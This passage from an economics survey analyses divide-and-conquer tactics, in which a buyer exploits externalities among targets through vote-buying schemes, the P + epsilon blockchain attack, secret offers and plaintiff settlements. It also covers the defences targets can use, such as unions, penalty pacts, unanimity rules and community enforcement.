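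*Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Moldovanu and Jehiel, 1995) describes another source of delay. A sale harms the bidders who miss out, by an amount that depends on who gets the object. In a long negotiation with a deadline, a sale may be possible only in several stages before the deadline. Genicot and Ray's delays depend on the targets' expectations about later offers, not on a deadline.

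### What the result depends on

The three-target illustration depends heavily on three assumptions: contracts are permanent, there is only one buyer, and the targets do not pay one another. Changing each assumption has a different effect.

#### Permanent contracts

Suppose targets who had signed could leave at any time. The two who signed for 2 could then leave together and earn 6 each. To keep them, the buyer would have to pay the coordinated price of 18 instead of 14. It would still profit, so the right to leave would help the targets but not save the group. In the ten-target illustration, the right to leave would save the group, because the coordinated price of 55 is more than the 42 the buyer earns.

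Renegotiation is a weaker protection because it can undo the waste, but the targets still have to pay for their release. When all three targets have signed for a total of 14, the buyer earns 7, so the four parties have 21 between them. They would have 30 if they cancelled the contracts. The buyer would agree to cancel for any payment above 7, which would leave the targets with between 14 and 23.

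The parties might not get that far, either. Ray summarizes his 2007 paper with Kyle Hyndman on agreements that can change only with the consent of everyone who signed them. In three-player games with externalities, each player has enough veto power for a general efficiency result to hold. With four players, as with the buyer and its three targets, there are games in which every equilibrium is inefficient, wherever the players start, if their strategies depend only on the current situation.

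#### A single buyer

Competition between buyers can protect the targets even if no buyer wants to protect them. Suppose a second buyer also earns 7 from each target. The first target still demands 10, so whoever signs it loses 3. A lone buyer recovers this loss by signing the other two for 2 each. With two buyers, signing the first target would make the others cheaper for both, and the buyers would bid against each other until the price reached 7. Neither buyer wants to sign the first target because it couldn't recover the loss, so all three targets stay free.

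This protection disappears if the buyers can agree to divide the targets among themselves, or if they can jointly contract with the early targets and share the cost.

#### No payments among targets

After the first target has signed, the other two would earn 6 each by staying free, but they sign for 2 each. If the second refuses, the buyer can offer the third up to 7, which is 1 more than it would earn by refusing too. The second target would gain 4 from the third's refusal, so it could promise the third slightly more than 1 per period for staying free and still gain almost 3.

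The third target would have to turn down the buyer's permanent contract in return for payments that the second target has every reason to stop once the buyer leaves. If the buyer can return, the second target has a reason to keep paying, but the third can take the money for a while and then sign with the buyer. The agreement is reliable only if someone can enforce it on both targets.

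## Payments tied to the outcome, and offers made in secret

A joint refusal protects targets best when they all answer at once and each payment depends only on the recipient's own answer. If payments also depend on the other targets' answers, the buyer can defeat the refusal without approaching targets one at a time. Keeping offers secret from other targets makes it harder for the buyer to pay some well and leave out the rest, but targets may still sign because each expects the others to.

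### Why talk fails against payments for decisive votes

In the voting version of the running example, a buyer using Dal Bó's scheme could promise each target 10.1 for a decisive yes vote and 0.1 for any other yes vote. The table shows one target's payoff, including the payment, under this scheme and under a flat payment of 0.1 for any yes vote.

| | Fewer than two others accept | Exactly two others accept | Three or four others accept |
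|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, extra pay for a decisive vote | 0.1 | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| Accept, flat payment | 0.1 | −9.9 | −9.9 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | −10 |

With the extra pay, accepting is better than refusing by 0.1 in every column, so all five targets accept and the buyer pays 0.5 in total. Each target ends up with −9.9, although each would have had 0 if all five had refused.

This outcome is still coalition-proof. Any other plan requires at least one target to refuse, and that target could gain 0.1 by accepting instead. So no group has a self-enforcing plan to refuse, and talking helps the targets no more than it helps players in any prisoner's dilemma.

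The targets can still defeat the measure under the flat payment. As with the equal offers of 9 described earlier, two can take the money while three refuse, and the buyer will have wasted 0.2.

For this to work, the targets must coordinate on who refuses. Suppose they can't, and each accepts independently with the same probability. The chance that exactly two of the other four accept is then at most 37.5%, so voting yes reduces a target's expected payoff by at most 3.75. A flat payment slightly above that to each target wins all five votes for about 18.75 in total, compared with 50 if the targets can coordinate. The large-majority bribes of Louis-Sidois and Musolff rely on a similar effect, even though their buyer expects the bribed members to play the equilibrium those members like best.

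#### What the extra 0.1 does

The small payment for votes that are not decisive stops the targets from limiting their losses by drawing lots. Suppose the buyer pays 10.1 for a decisive yes vote and nothing for any other. If exactly three targets accept, each is decisive and collects 10.1, so the buyer owes 30.3. The two who refuse lose 10 whatever they do, so they have no reason to change. The five targets could therefore draw lots for the three paid places, which would reduce their average loss from 10 to 3.94. If the buyer also pays 0.1 for a yes vote that is not decisive, each refuser can gain by accepting. If even one of them does, no vote is decisive and the buyer owes only 0.4.

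In an earlier version of his paper, Dal Bó gives a different reason for the small payment. He says that without it, three voters could move to an equilibrium in which two refuse and one accepts. This seems to be a mistake, since either refuser could then cast the decisive vote and be slightly better off. He is still right that, with the small payment, universal acceptance is the only equilibrium.

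### What the buyer must be able to promise and observe

The buyer never pays the 10.1, but the targets must believe that it would. The most it could owe is 30.3, if exactly three accept, and it would then have gained 40. If success were worth only 25, the targets might doubt the promise. Dal Bó studied a three-member committee that ignores public offers worth more in total than the buyer stands to gain, and found that a buyer who could afford to compensate some majority in full need not pay anyone more than a trivial sum. A buyer believed to be rich, or to want the measure badly, can therefore get votes for less, whereas in ordinary trade a buyer would hide its eagerness.

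The scheme can also work when the buyer knows only the largest amount any target could lose. The buyer can promise everyone that amount, at no extra cost as long as no vote is decisive. But a larger promise is harder to believe. If the buyer in the example promised 25 for a decisive vote, it could owe 75, more than it would gain.

The buyer must also see how each target voted. With a secret ballot, it can reward only the result, for example by promising three targets 10.1 each if the measure passes. Dal Bó shows that this costs about as much as buying a majority of votes at full price, which is 30 in the running example. In committees of more than three, a buyer who learns the vote count but not the individual votes could publicly promise payments that depend on the count and make universal acceptance the only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. This scheme fails if voters randomize.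 It also requires every voter to know the whole list of bribes, so in a general election the buyer would have to advertise them in the mass media.

Open voting has an advantage when voters answer to someone else. A legislator who votes for a harmful bill may lose the next election even if the bill would have passed anyway, so the buyer must compensate for that loss even when the vote is not decisive. If each target lost 1 by voting yes, the price in the running example would rise from almost nothing to a little over 4, because the buyer needs four acceptances to ensure that no single vote is decisive. Reluctance to break a promise would have the same effect if it were worth more than 0.1 to a target. Talk might therefore help people who value their word, but the buyer can overcome a mild reluctance by paying slightly more.

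### Repeated votes and changes to the rules

Besides contracts that penalize yes votes, Dal Bó mentions repeated dealings as a way to escape the scheme. He does not model repeated dealings, but a simple calculation shows the effect they could have.

Suppose the buyer brings a similar measure to the same five targets every year. The targets agree to refuse for as long as everyone has refused, and to accept every later offer once anyone breaks the agreement. A target who accepts gains 0.1 this year and then loses 9.9 in every later year. If each year counts for 90% of the one before, those future losses are worth 89.1 today, so a payment of 0.1 is far too small to break the agreement.

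This protection fails if everyone knows which vote will be the last. All five will accept in that vote, so they have nothing to lose by accepting in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier vote. The threat may also be hard to carry out, because after a breach all five would do better to forgive it and resume refusing than to accept harmful measures forever, and targets who can talk are likely to notice this.

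A group can also protect itself by changing its voting rule. In one of Dal Bó's models, the members hear the buyer's offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the measure. Unanimity would make every vote decisive, so the buyer would have to compensate everyone in full. The buyer can't pay directly for votes against the switch because they are secret, so to prevent it, the buyer must make enough members expect to be better off with the measure than without it. The table applies his formula to the running example.

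| Votes needed to switch to unanimity | Opponents needed to stop the switch | Price of the measure, slightly more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 |

If one or two votes are enough to change the rule to unanimity, the price exceeds the 40 that the buyer would gain. The group doesn't need money or a court to enforce its decision, but members can also demand unanimity to block useful measures. If one vote is enough to require unanimity, every member has a veto over everything the committee does. Dal Bó suggests that legislatures use a milder form of the unanimity protection when they choose how many committees a bill must pass through.

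### The P + epsilon attack

A similar scheme appeared independently in the design of blockchain systems. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits it to Andrew Miller. It targeted SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which users vote on whether a statement is true and everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward, P. Users who expect the others to vote honestly have a reason to vote honestly too.

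Suppose five users vote, each user who votes with the majority gets 10, and the honest answer is "false". An attacker promises 10.1 to everyone who votes "true" if the majority votes "false", and nothing otherwise. A user who expects "false" to win can get 10 by voting honestly or 10.1 by voting "true". A user who expects "true" to win gets 10 for voting "true" and nothing for voting honestly. All five therefore vote "true", and the attacker pays nothing. The attacker can make the promise credible by locking it into a contract that a blockchain executes automatically, or by having a trusted third party hold the money.

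Unlike Dal Bó's buyer, the attacker insures the voters against being on the losing side. The voters also lose nothing when the attack succeeds, since each still gets 10. A successful attack instead harms the people who rely on the answer.

#### Can the voters turn the bribe against the attacker?

Buterin considers a form of *counter-coordination* in which just over half the users vote honestly and the rest vote for the attacker's answer. The honest answer wins, so the attacker has to pay the minority. With five users, three would get 10 each and two would get 10.1 each, for a total of 50.2 instead of 50. Buterin thinks the plan would fail because users who choose their votes at random, with a 49% chance of voting for the attacker's answer, could each earn more by raising that chance. If they all reason this way, everyone votes for the attacker's answer and the attacker again pays nothing.

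This argument is convincing for a large crowd, where a single vote is unlikely to change the outcome. It is weaker for a small group that can decide exactly who votes which way. If three of the five vote honestly and one of those three switches, the majority switches too, and that user still gets 10. Nobody gains by leaving the plan, although the three honest voters don't lose by leaving it either. The attacker could give them a reason to switch by adding 0.1 for every vote for its answer, like the small payment in Dal Bó's scheme. It would then win all five votes for 0.5.

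Another defence is to require users to put down large deposits, which they can lose by voting with the minority. The attacker's promise must then cover the lost deposit as well as the reward. A successful attack still costs almost nothing, but the attacker has to prove it could pay much more. Buterin suggests designers might assume that nobody has that much money.

Buterin also applies the argument to Bitcoin, where miners then earned 25 bitcoins for adding a block to the version of the transaction record that prevailed. An attacker who wanted to spend the same coins twice could promise to pay miners 25.01 bitcoins for working on the attacker's version if that version lost. If the attacker defrauded many people at once, no single victim would have a strong reason to pay for the defence. Buterin acknowledges that Bitcoin had survived despite this weakness, perhaps because enough miners were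 altruistic to make attackers unsure of success. Such a scheme may therefore be harder to carry out than the payoff table suggests.

### When targets cannot see one another's offers

Secrecy creates a different problem for the buyer. Suppose it tries to divide and conquer in the contract version of the running example by offering 10 each to A, B and C, and nothing to D and E. (As before, each payment must be very slightly more than 10.) Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, found that this plan can fail when each target sees only its own offer.

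The outcome depends on what a target infers from an offer that it did not expect. Economists who study contracts mostly use two assumptions about this:

- With *passive beliefs*, the target continues to think that the others have received the offers it originally expected them to get.
- With *wary beliefs*, the target thinks that the buyer has made the others whatever offers are best for the buyer, given the offer that the target has just seen.

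Suppose everyone expects the buyer to follow the plan, but it secretly offers D and E 0.1 each. With passive beliefs, D and E still think that A, B and C have offers of 10 and will sign. They expect to lose 10 anyway, so they take the 0.1. The buyer now needs only one of the three expensive signatures, so it offers nothing to the other two and pays 10.2 instead of 30. Because the buyer prefers this to the original plan, the plan is not an equilibrium.

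Wary beliefs lead to the same result through a longer argument, which Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015) set out in lecture slides for the paper. For the plan to work, targets must refuse any offer below 10, since otherwise the buyer would offer less. So when D is offered 0.1, it assumes that the buyer expects it to refuse and has bought three other signatures at full price. D concludes that refusing would be useless and accepts, which contradicts the assumption that it refuses low offers.

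The plan would work under some other beliefs. If D assumes that everyone else has also received 0.1, it expects them to refuse, so it refuses too, and the buyer can't replace expensive signatures with cheap ones. But Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider such beliefs unrealistic, because D would have to think that the buyer had chosen its other offers badly or misjudged which offers the targets would accept. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) extends the result for passive beliefs to a broader class of problems, including labour relations, legal settlements and the adoption of new technology.

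#### What secrecy leaves intact

Miscoordination survives secrecy whatever the targets believe. When they all sign for nothing, the buyer has no cheaper offer to switch to.

Payments for decisive votes also work when offers are secret. Accepting is better for each target whatever the others do, so a target doesn't need to know what the buyer has offered the others. Dal Bó assumes that only the recipient sees each offer, which seems natural for an illegal bribe.

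Segal and Whinston, whose model Miklós-Thal and Shaffer use, remarked that their own results would change little if targets could not observe one another's offers. The two positions can be reconciled. In the running example, three targets will each sign for slightly more than 10 regardless of what they believe about the others, so the buyer can guarantee itself a profit of almost 10 whether its offers are secret or public.

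Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's result concerns whether the targets can expect the buyer to keep paying three of them in full. Under passive or wary beliefs, the buyer would try to replace those expensive signatures with cheap ones. If the targets then learned to refuse cheap offers, the buyer would go back to paying three of them in full. In the only equilibrium where nobody randomizes, the targets sign for nothing. If talk rules that out, the buyer's offers or the targets' answers must be unpredictable, but the buyer still expects to earn at least about 10.

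The two positions therefore differ in their assumption about how D interprets an unexpected small offer. This assumption determines whether the buyer will stick to paying three targets in full, but not whether doing so is profitable. If success were worth only 25, the buyer would lose money by paying three targets 10 each. Targets who expected one another to refuse would then be safe with public offers, and also with secret ones under passive or wary beliefs.

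In *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities*, Segal and Whinston (2003) look for conclusions that don't depend on arbitrary assumptions about beliefs. They let the buyer offer a target a menu of contracts from which the buyer later chooses, and show that this limits the possible equilibrium outcomes. People may not behave as any of these models predict. In a laboratory experiment on exclusive contracts, Landeo and Spier found that secret offers reduced the seller's ability to exclude a rival profitably.

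### If the targets show one another their offers

Suppose the five targets can compare written offers before they answer. D and E have offers of 0.1 and expected A, B and C to have offers of 10, but they find that only A does. The buyer needs at least two of the other four to sign, and it has offered none of them enough. The secret substitution therefore fails, because the four can refuse together and none of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

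Disclosure therefore stops the buyer from getting signatures for less than the coordinated price of 30. But it also makes the original plan workable again. If D and E see that A, B and C have offers of 10, they know the buyer will succeed. The three signers break even, and D and E lose 10 each without compensation. Comparing offers openly gives the targets the same protection as public offers, which isn't enough when success is worth 40 to the buyer.

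B and C have the strongest reason to speak up if the buyer cheats. They expected 10, received nothing, and will lose 10 if the others sign. But a target can show an offer and can't show that it has none, so D and E would have to take B and C's word for it. This should not be a serious obstacle in the contract version, where a signer gains nothing by lying. In the voting version, a target that plans to take the buyer's money benefits when others refuse, so it has a reason to hide its own offer and urge them to hold out.

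A target with a good offer has less reason to disclose it. Target A will sign and break even no matter what the others do, so even a small reward for confidentiality could keep it silent. Each target would then have to judge the buyer's plan from the offers the others were willing to show.

The buyer itself may sometimes want disclosure. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that binding public announcements could explain why unequal contracts appear in practice despite the problem of secret offers. A seller could also publish a rule that entitles customers to compensation if they buy a certain quantity or meet a loyalty requirement. It could still make secret offers to customers who didn't qualify, but it would find it hard to refuse payment to those who did.

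Comparing offers does little to protect targets from a buyer who pays extra for decisive votes. If all five targets show one another their offers of 10.1 for a decisive vote and 0.1 otherwise, they can work out that the buyer will pay only 0.5 in total, but each still does better by accepting. Comparing offers could help them only by revealing that the buyer had promised more than it could pay. In the running example, the buyer would owe at most 30.3 and gain 40, so it could pay what it promised.

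## Binding agreements among targets

Several of the buyer's methods make accepting pay better than refusing, whatever the other targets have promised. But if a promise to refuse is enforceable, and targets would lose more by breaking it than the buyer will pay them, they will refuse even if they don't trust one another.

### Selling as a single unit

The strongest agreement turns the five targets of the running example into one seller. Suppose they form a union, give it the sole right to answer the buyer, and instruct it to sell all five acceptances or none. The union demands at least the full loss of 50, so the buyer, who gains only 40, gives up. The buyer can no longer favour individual targets, leave them out, approach them first or reward them for a decisive vote.

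A union doesn't block every purchase. If success were worth 80 to the buyer, the two sides could agree on any price between 50 and 80. Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that a politician who sells alone to a lobbyist may get a price near the bottom of such a range, because each counter-offer risks exposure and the politician, with a reputation for honesty to protect, has more to lose than the lobbyist. But even the lowest price in the range would cover the union members' losses.

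The union's protection does not extend to people outside it. Rasmusen and Ramseyer point out that legislators can organize either to refuse bribes or to charge more for them. They cite one observer's estimate that members of Japan's governing party, who belonged to disciplined factions, received $2.5 billion in payoffs between 1966 and 1975.

### A penalty for breaking ranks

Many groups cannot hand over their members' rights in this way, but they may be able to sign a pact. Suppose all five targets in the voting version promise to vote no, and anyone who votes yes forfeits an amount P to a charity. Without the pact, a buyer who pays extra for decisive votes wins for pennies. With it, a yes vote costs a target P, plus another 10 if the vote is decisive. The buyer has two ways to attack:

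- *Buy four votes.* The measure would pass without any one of them, so a target who goes back to refusing saves only P. The buyer promises each of the four slightly more than P for a yes vote, and a further 10 if that vote is decisive. All four accept, no vote is decisive, and the buyer pays about 4P.
- *Buy three votes.* Each vote is now decisive, so a target who refuses saves P + 10. The buyer pays about 3P + 30.

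A fifth vote would add another P to the cost and achieve nothing. Four votes cost less than three if the penalty P is below 30, because 4P is then less than 3P + 30.

| Penalty | Cost of four votes | Cost of three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 30 | 120 | 120 |

When the buyer makes all its offers at once, no other set of offers is cheaper, because no target will accept less than it would save by refusing. A penalty above 10 therefore deters a buyer with 40 to spend. The contract version gives the same figures.

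A buyer is easier to stop if it cannot prove that it would keep its promises. If only three of the four targets accepted, the buyer would owe 3P + 30. That exceeds 40 when the penalty P is above 3.33, and the targets might then doubt that the buyer would pay.

The penalty of 10 is the buyer's gain of 40 divided by four, the number of votes that leaves nobody pivotal. It equals one target's loss only by coincidence. In a group of 100 where a measure needs 51 votes and is worth 1,000 to the buyer, the penalty has to exceed 1,000/52, or about 19.23. If the group and the gain both double, with 101 votes needed out of 200, the figure is 19.61, so the larger group can protect itself with nearly the same penalty per member.

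#### If the buyer asks the targets in turn

Making offers one at a time overcame an unenforced agreement to refuse, but it does not overcome this pact. If the penalty is 11, a target demands 21 when its refusal would end the purchase and 11 when it would not.

1. If the first two targets refuse, the buyer needs all three of the others, who would cost 63. It gives up.
2. If only the first refuses, the second can therefore stop the purchase and demands 21. The buyer would then need two of the last three, at a cost of 21 + 11 = 32. The total of 53 is too much, so it gives up here as well.
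3. The first target can therefore stop the purchase alone and demands 21. Two of the other four would then cost 11 each. The total is 43, so the buyer never starts.

With a penalty of 9, the same steps show that the buyer would continue after one refusal. The first target is then no longer pivotal, and the buyer gets three votes for 9 each. The threshold is again a penalty of 10. It would rise to 13.33 if the buyer could commit in advance to keep buying at a loss after a refusal, because the buyer would then pay only 3P.

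#### Who should receive the forfeits

The pact becomes stronger if the forfeits go to the members who kept their word. Suppose four members have defected. A defector who goes back to refusing saves P and gains another 1.5P by splitting the other three forfeits with the remaining loyal member. The buyer must now pay each defector 2.5P, or 10P in total, so a penalty above 4 is enough. Buying three votes would cost 5P + 30, which is 50 when P is 4.

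A drawback of this arrangement is that if four members defect and each pays a penalty of 4, the loyal one collects 16 and loses only 10. That member might therefore quietly help the buyer persuade the others.

### Plaintiffs who face one defendant

Lawsuits show how these devices work when the targets' strength comes from sharing costs. Che and Spier (2007), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, study N plaintiffs who claim damages of D in total from one defendant. A trial costs the plaintiffs a fixed amount C, which those who go to court divide equally. A plaintiff who goes to trial in a group of n therefore receives

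D/N − C/n.

The defendant is the buyer here, and a plaintiff who settles is a target who accepts. Each settlement leaves fewer plaintiffs to share the cost of a trial, which makes a trial less attractive to the rest.

Rutkowski and Stremitzer's *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* gives an example with two plaintiffs who have $3 in damages each and can share a trial cost of $4. They would gain $1 each by going to trial together, but either would lose $1 by going alone. The defendant can therefore offer one plaintiff slightly more than $1 and the other nothing. The first plaintiff settles, the other no longer has a case worth bringing, and the defendant pays about $1 instead of the $2 that the claims are worth jointly.

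Che and Spier assume that the plaintiffs can make any self-enforcing agreement to refuse, so the defendant has to pay a price that plaintiffs who coordinate would accept. With N plaintiffs, total damages D and trial cost C, the defendant offers the i-th plaintiff D/N − C/i, or nothing if that is negative. If damages are 100 and a trial costs 40, the claims are jointly worth 60, but the total settlement falls as the number of plaintiffs rises.

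| Plaintiffs | Total settlement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 28.67 |
| 10 | 26.17 |
| Very many | 23.35 |

When no plaintiff could profitably sue alone, the defendant can do even better by approaching them one at a time, and all of them settle for nothing. Letting the plaintiffs make the demands doesn't help them. In the two-plaintiff example, the defendant can accept one demand and reject the other, which leaves the rejected plaintiff unable to sue. Each plaintiff undercuts the other to avoid being rejected, and both get nothing in any equilibrium where nobody randomizes.

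#### Three remedies

Che and Spier show that any one of three arrangements restores the full joint value when the defendant makes all its offers at once.

Under a unanimity rule, the plaintiffs agree that they will all settle or all go to trial, and that any one of them can choose trial for the whole group. The outcome then depends on the plaintiff with the smallest offer. With five plaintiffs in the example above, a trial gives each of them 12, so the defendant must offer everyone at least 12 to settle.

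If the plaintiffs commit to rejecting unequal offers, the defendant must offer everyone the same amount, and the plaintiffs will all turn down anything below 12. A court can impose this commitment by forbidding discriminatory settlements, and Che and Spier note that courts often intervene in class-action settlements to protect minority plaintiffs.

*Side payments.* In the two-plaintiff example, suppose the defendant offers the first plaintiff $1.01 and the second nothing. The second can pay the first 2 cents to go to trial. The first then gets $1.02 and the second gets 98 cents. The same method works against divide and conquer in the contract version of the running example. If A, B and C have offers of 10.1 and D and E have none, D can promise A 0.2 to refuse. To avoid being outbid, the buyer must cover the whole loss of 50.

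These side payments need enforcement, and D and E have to settle which of them will pay.

A ban on unequal offers can fail when the defendant approaches the plaintiffs in turn. In the two-plaintiff case, the defendant offers the first plaintiff nothing. If the first accepts, the second can no longer sue and also settles for nothing, so the terms are equal. If the first refuses, the defendant has no earlier settlement to match and can settle with the second for slightly more than $1, leaving the first without a case. The first therefore settles for nothing. To prevent this, the rule would have to give plaintiffs who refused earlier any better offer made later.

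#### The same problem in other areas of law

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, describe similar tactics in labour law, bankruptcy, constitutional design, international law and antitrust, and discuss possible policy responses. Some existing legal rules resemble Che and Spier's remedies. In the United States, an employer whose workers have chosen a union must bargain with the union and may not bypass it to make separate deals with individual workers. Bankruptcy courts can recover certain payments that an insolvent debtor made to favoured creditors shortly before filing.

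Posner and colleagues examine tactics that include sabotaging communication, paying bribes and imposing penalties, and these call for different remedies. The earlier two-target game with a payment of 5 is a *Stag Hunt*, in which cooperation is best for both players but risky for each. Protecting the targets' ability to talk may be enough in that game, but a payment of 8 makes it a prisoner's dilemma, which also calls for a penalty.

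Posner and colleagues also discuss when divide and conquer benefits society. Firms that fix prices gain by sticking together, and antitrust authorities break up these cartels by offering leniency to the first member who confesses. A law that enforced every joint refusal would protect cartels as well as customers.

### Pacts built from separate contracts

A pact among all the targets may be impossible if some of them cannot deal with one another directly. Watson (2024), in *Contractual Chains*, asks whether private contracts between pairs can replace it. In the model, each person can contract only with certain others, but a chain of such links connects everyone. Two people can make payments between themselves depend on a third person's actions, but not on that person's contracts.

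Watson's solution uses *assurance contracts*, in which one party guarantees the behaviour of others. Suppose the five targets form a line from A to E, and each can contract only with their neighbours. E promises D to refuse the buyer. D promises C that D and E will refuse, C promises B that C, D and E will refuse, and B promises A that everyone from B to E will refuse. Each promise carries the same penalty. If E accepts, E owes D the penalty, D owes it to C, C to B, and B to A. The payments cancel out for B, C and D, so E in effect compensates A, with whom E has no contract.

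Few people would guarantee the conduct of strangers before knowing that the other contracts in the chain were in place. Watson's contracts therefore begin as tentative agreements that people make in sequence and can cancel for a fee. This *cancellation penalty* discourages people from withdrawing for minor reasons but still lets them leave if the terms become very bad for them, such as when another contract collapses.

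A draft of Watson (2021) includes an example that shows why a contract must sometimes cover outsiders. Two firms collaborate on a project, and each relies on its own supplier. If both suppliers do their part, each firm earns 6 and each supplier earns 2. But a supplier can secure 4 by refusing to contract and acting in its own interest, so the firm that relies on it must pay it at least 2 and keeps at most 4. That firm would earn 5 if it let its supplier go and the other supplier still did its part. The other firm's earnings would then fall from 6 to 2 or less, so it needs a contract that makes its partner pay if the partner's supplier doesn't perform.

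Watson proves that a suitable procedure for making contracts can support an efficient outcome whatever the parties' payoffs, as long as the links connect everyone. The same procedure also has inefficient equilibria, so the parties must still coordinate on a good one. They must also be able to prove to a court what everyone did. In the 2021 draft, Watson shows that inefficiency may be unavoidable when they can prove only part of it. Proving all of it is difficult when the buyer pays in secret or the targets vote by secret ballot.

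### Getting the pact started

The calculations so far assume that all five targets have joined the pact. A target outside it can accept a very small offer from the buyer, so the members need a larger penalty. The table gives the penalty needed to stop simultaneous offers from a buyer with 40 to spend, when the forfeited money goes to charity.

| Members of the pact | Penalty needed, more than |
|---|---|
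| 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 13.33 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 2 or fewer | No penalty is enough |

If the pact has three members, for example, the buyer gets the two outsiders for almost nothing but must also buy two members, at P each, so that nobody is pivotal. If it has two members, the buyer can ignore the pact and pay the three outsiders 10 each.

A pact of three with a penalty above 20 protects the two outsiders as well as it protects its members, so if organizing costs each member something, every target would rather be an outsider. A threat to drop the pact unless all five join is not credible, because four willing members would be better off forming it without the fifth, and the fifth knows this. The threat becomes credible only when three are left, because if one of them refused, the other two could not stop the buyer.

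The Coase theorem holds that people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson reply that people must first decide whether to take part. In their model of a public good, everyone decides independently, and only those who take part then bargain. An efficient equilibrium exists, but even very small costs of taking part can eliminate it. Watson mentions a related model by Ellingsen and Paltseva, in which everyone can join a single contract, but efficiency is not guaranteed if people can commit to staying out.

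In a group of five, three members who know one another might still organize a pact. A pact is less likely in a group of 100 where the buyer needs 51 votes, because it needs at least 50 members. A person who cannot tell whether 49 others will join has little reason to think their own membership matters.

An outsider with a stake in the outcome could get around this problem by organizing the targets. Robert Innes and Richard Sexton, in *Strategic Buyers and Exclusionary Contracts* (1994), considered customers who can form coalitions with the rival that the monopolist wants to keep out. In the contract version of the running example, the rival could sign long-term supply contracts with three of the five customers. A cancellation fee above 20 would then protect the market, and the rival would have its own reasons to draft and enforce the contracts. The monopolist can still respond, and Che and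 Spier list Innes and Sexton's setting among those in which divide-and-conquer offers naturally arise. If the rival can waive the cancellation fees, the monopolist might also pay it to release the customers.

#### A buyer who is there first

A pact offers little protection if the buyer can interfere while the targets are still negotiating it. Suppose the pact takes effect only if all five targets sign, and without it the buyer will win by paying for decisive votes. The buyer can offer two targets 0.1 each for staying out, plus 10 to either one if theirs is the only signature missing. Staying out is then better for both, whatever the others do. Since both stay out, the buyer doesn't owe either of them the 10 and stops the pact for a total of 0.2.

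This is the decisive-vote scheme applied one step earlier. A promise to join is as easy to buy as a promise to refuse, unless the targets have already made it binding. Standing organizations such as unions, parties and purchasing cooperatives are therefore safer than pacts formed in response to an offer.

### Leaders, rivals within the group and delay

An organization also needs someone to make its decisions, and the buyer can try to buy that person. Suppose the five targets let one of them cast all five votes. The leader's own loss is 10, so the buyer can win the leader over for slightly more than 10, whereas divide and conquer would have cost 30 if the targets had not organized.

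Rasmusen and Ramseyer note that a legislature's leader would be tempted to keep the proceeds and would run extraordinary legal and political risks. They suggest committees may solve this problem by making each legislator the leader for one kind of statute. A legislator who cheats the others then still depends on them for every other kind. A union could instead require every member to approve a sale, which restores the price of 50 but gives each member a veto.

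Members can also exploit one another when the group has no leader. *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* argues that fellow plaintiffs, as well as the defendant, can exploit a plaintiff, depending on how the parties structure the settlement talks.

Vetoes cause a different problem when a purchase is worth making. Suppose a developer needs licences from three patent holders for a product worth 100, and splits the remaining gain equally with each holder as they sign. The last to sign gets 50, the one before gets 25, and the first gets 12.50, so each has a reason to wait. If the developer could make take-it-or-leave-it offers, the patent holders would get less but have less reason to wait.

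Iaryczower and Oliveros (2023), in *Collective hold-up*, study a buyer who bargains with members of a group one at a time, with applications to lobbying, exclusive deals and complementary patents. They find that when the buyer's willingness to pay is large relative to what the members get from completion, the outcome is efficient only if the buyer holds the bargaining power. Giving the members more bargaining power causes delay and makes them worse off, even though nobody has private information and the buyer doesn't discriminate. If the problem is severe enough, members would prefer to give up considerable bargaining power.

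This is a serious objection to strengthening each target's individual position, but a weaker one to a union that bargains as a single party. Delay also isn't always bad for targets, since free agents in Genicot and Ray's model earn their full income for as long as they hold out.

Better coordination can also lead to more open conflict if the buyer doesn't know how much the targets stand to lose. Che and Spier show this in a model with two plaintiffs. Suppose each has a 10% chance of high damages of 9 and otherwise has low damages of 6, while a trial costs the plaintiffs 10 and the defendant 2. The chance of a trial is 1% if the plaintiffs decide separately. It rises to 19% if they share their information and can pay each other, because the defendant then chooses an offer that they accept only when both have low damages. The plaintiffs gain from coordinating, but the parties spend more on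 litigation.

### Enforcement without courts

Many groups cannot enforce a pact in court. A legislator, for instance, could hardly sue a colleague for breaking one by voting yes. Members can instead punish the person who broke the pact when they deal with them later.

Suppose the five targets also help one another in a way worth w a year to each, and they permanently exclude anyone who accepts the buyer's money. If each year counts for 90% of the one before, an excluded target loses 9w. This penalty exceeds 10, the level a written pact would need, when w is just over 1.11.

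In the earlier calculation for annual votes, any breach of the joint refusal led all five targets to accept every later offer, which left each of them 89.1 worse off. That threat does not deter a target who expects someone else to break the agreement anyway. The buyer can promise each target 0.1 for a yes vote, a further 10 if the vote is decisive this year, and a further 90 if nobody else accepts. Accepting is then better in every case, so all five accept and the buyer pays 0.50 in total. If the buyer returns every year, its promise of 90 is also believable, because ending the agreement is worth almost 40 a year to it.

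Punishment therefore works better when anyone who accepts is punished, whatever the others did. The targets can't fully ensure this by excluding one another. If four of the five accept together, they have little reason to exclude each other, and the fifth has little to withhold from them. The penalty is more reliable when it comes from a wider community, such as a village or a profession, and the buyer has not approached most of its members. Those members must be willing to shun a neighbour or colleague even when doing so hurts them too, as people in the Indian villages discussed in the next section sometimes are.

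The targets must also find out who accepted the buyer's offer. If they discover only one defection in four, the penalty must be 40 to have the same effect as a certain penalty of 10. This gives the buyer a reason to pay in secret and to sabotage the communication that would spread news of a defection. A secret ballot also hides defections, from both the group and the buyer.

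## Do groups that communicate hold out? Experiments and field evidence

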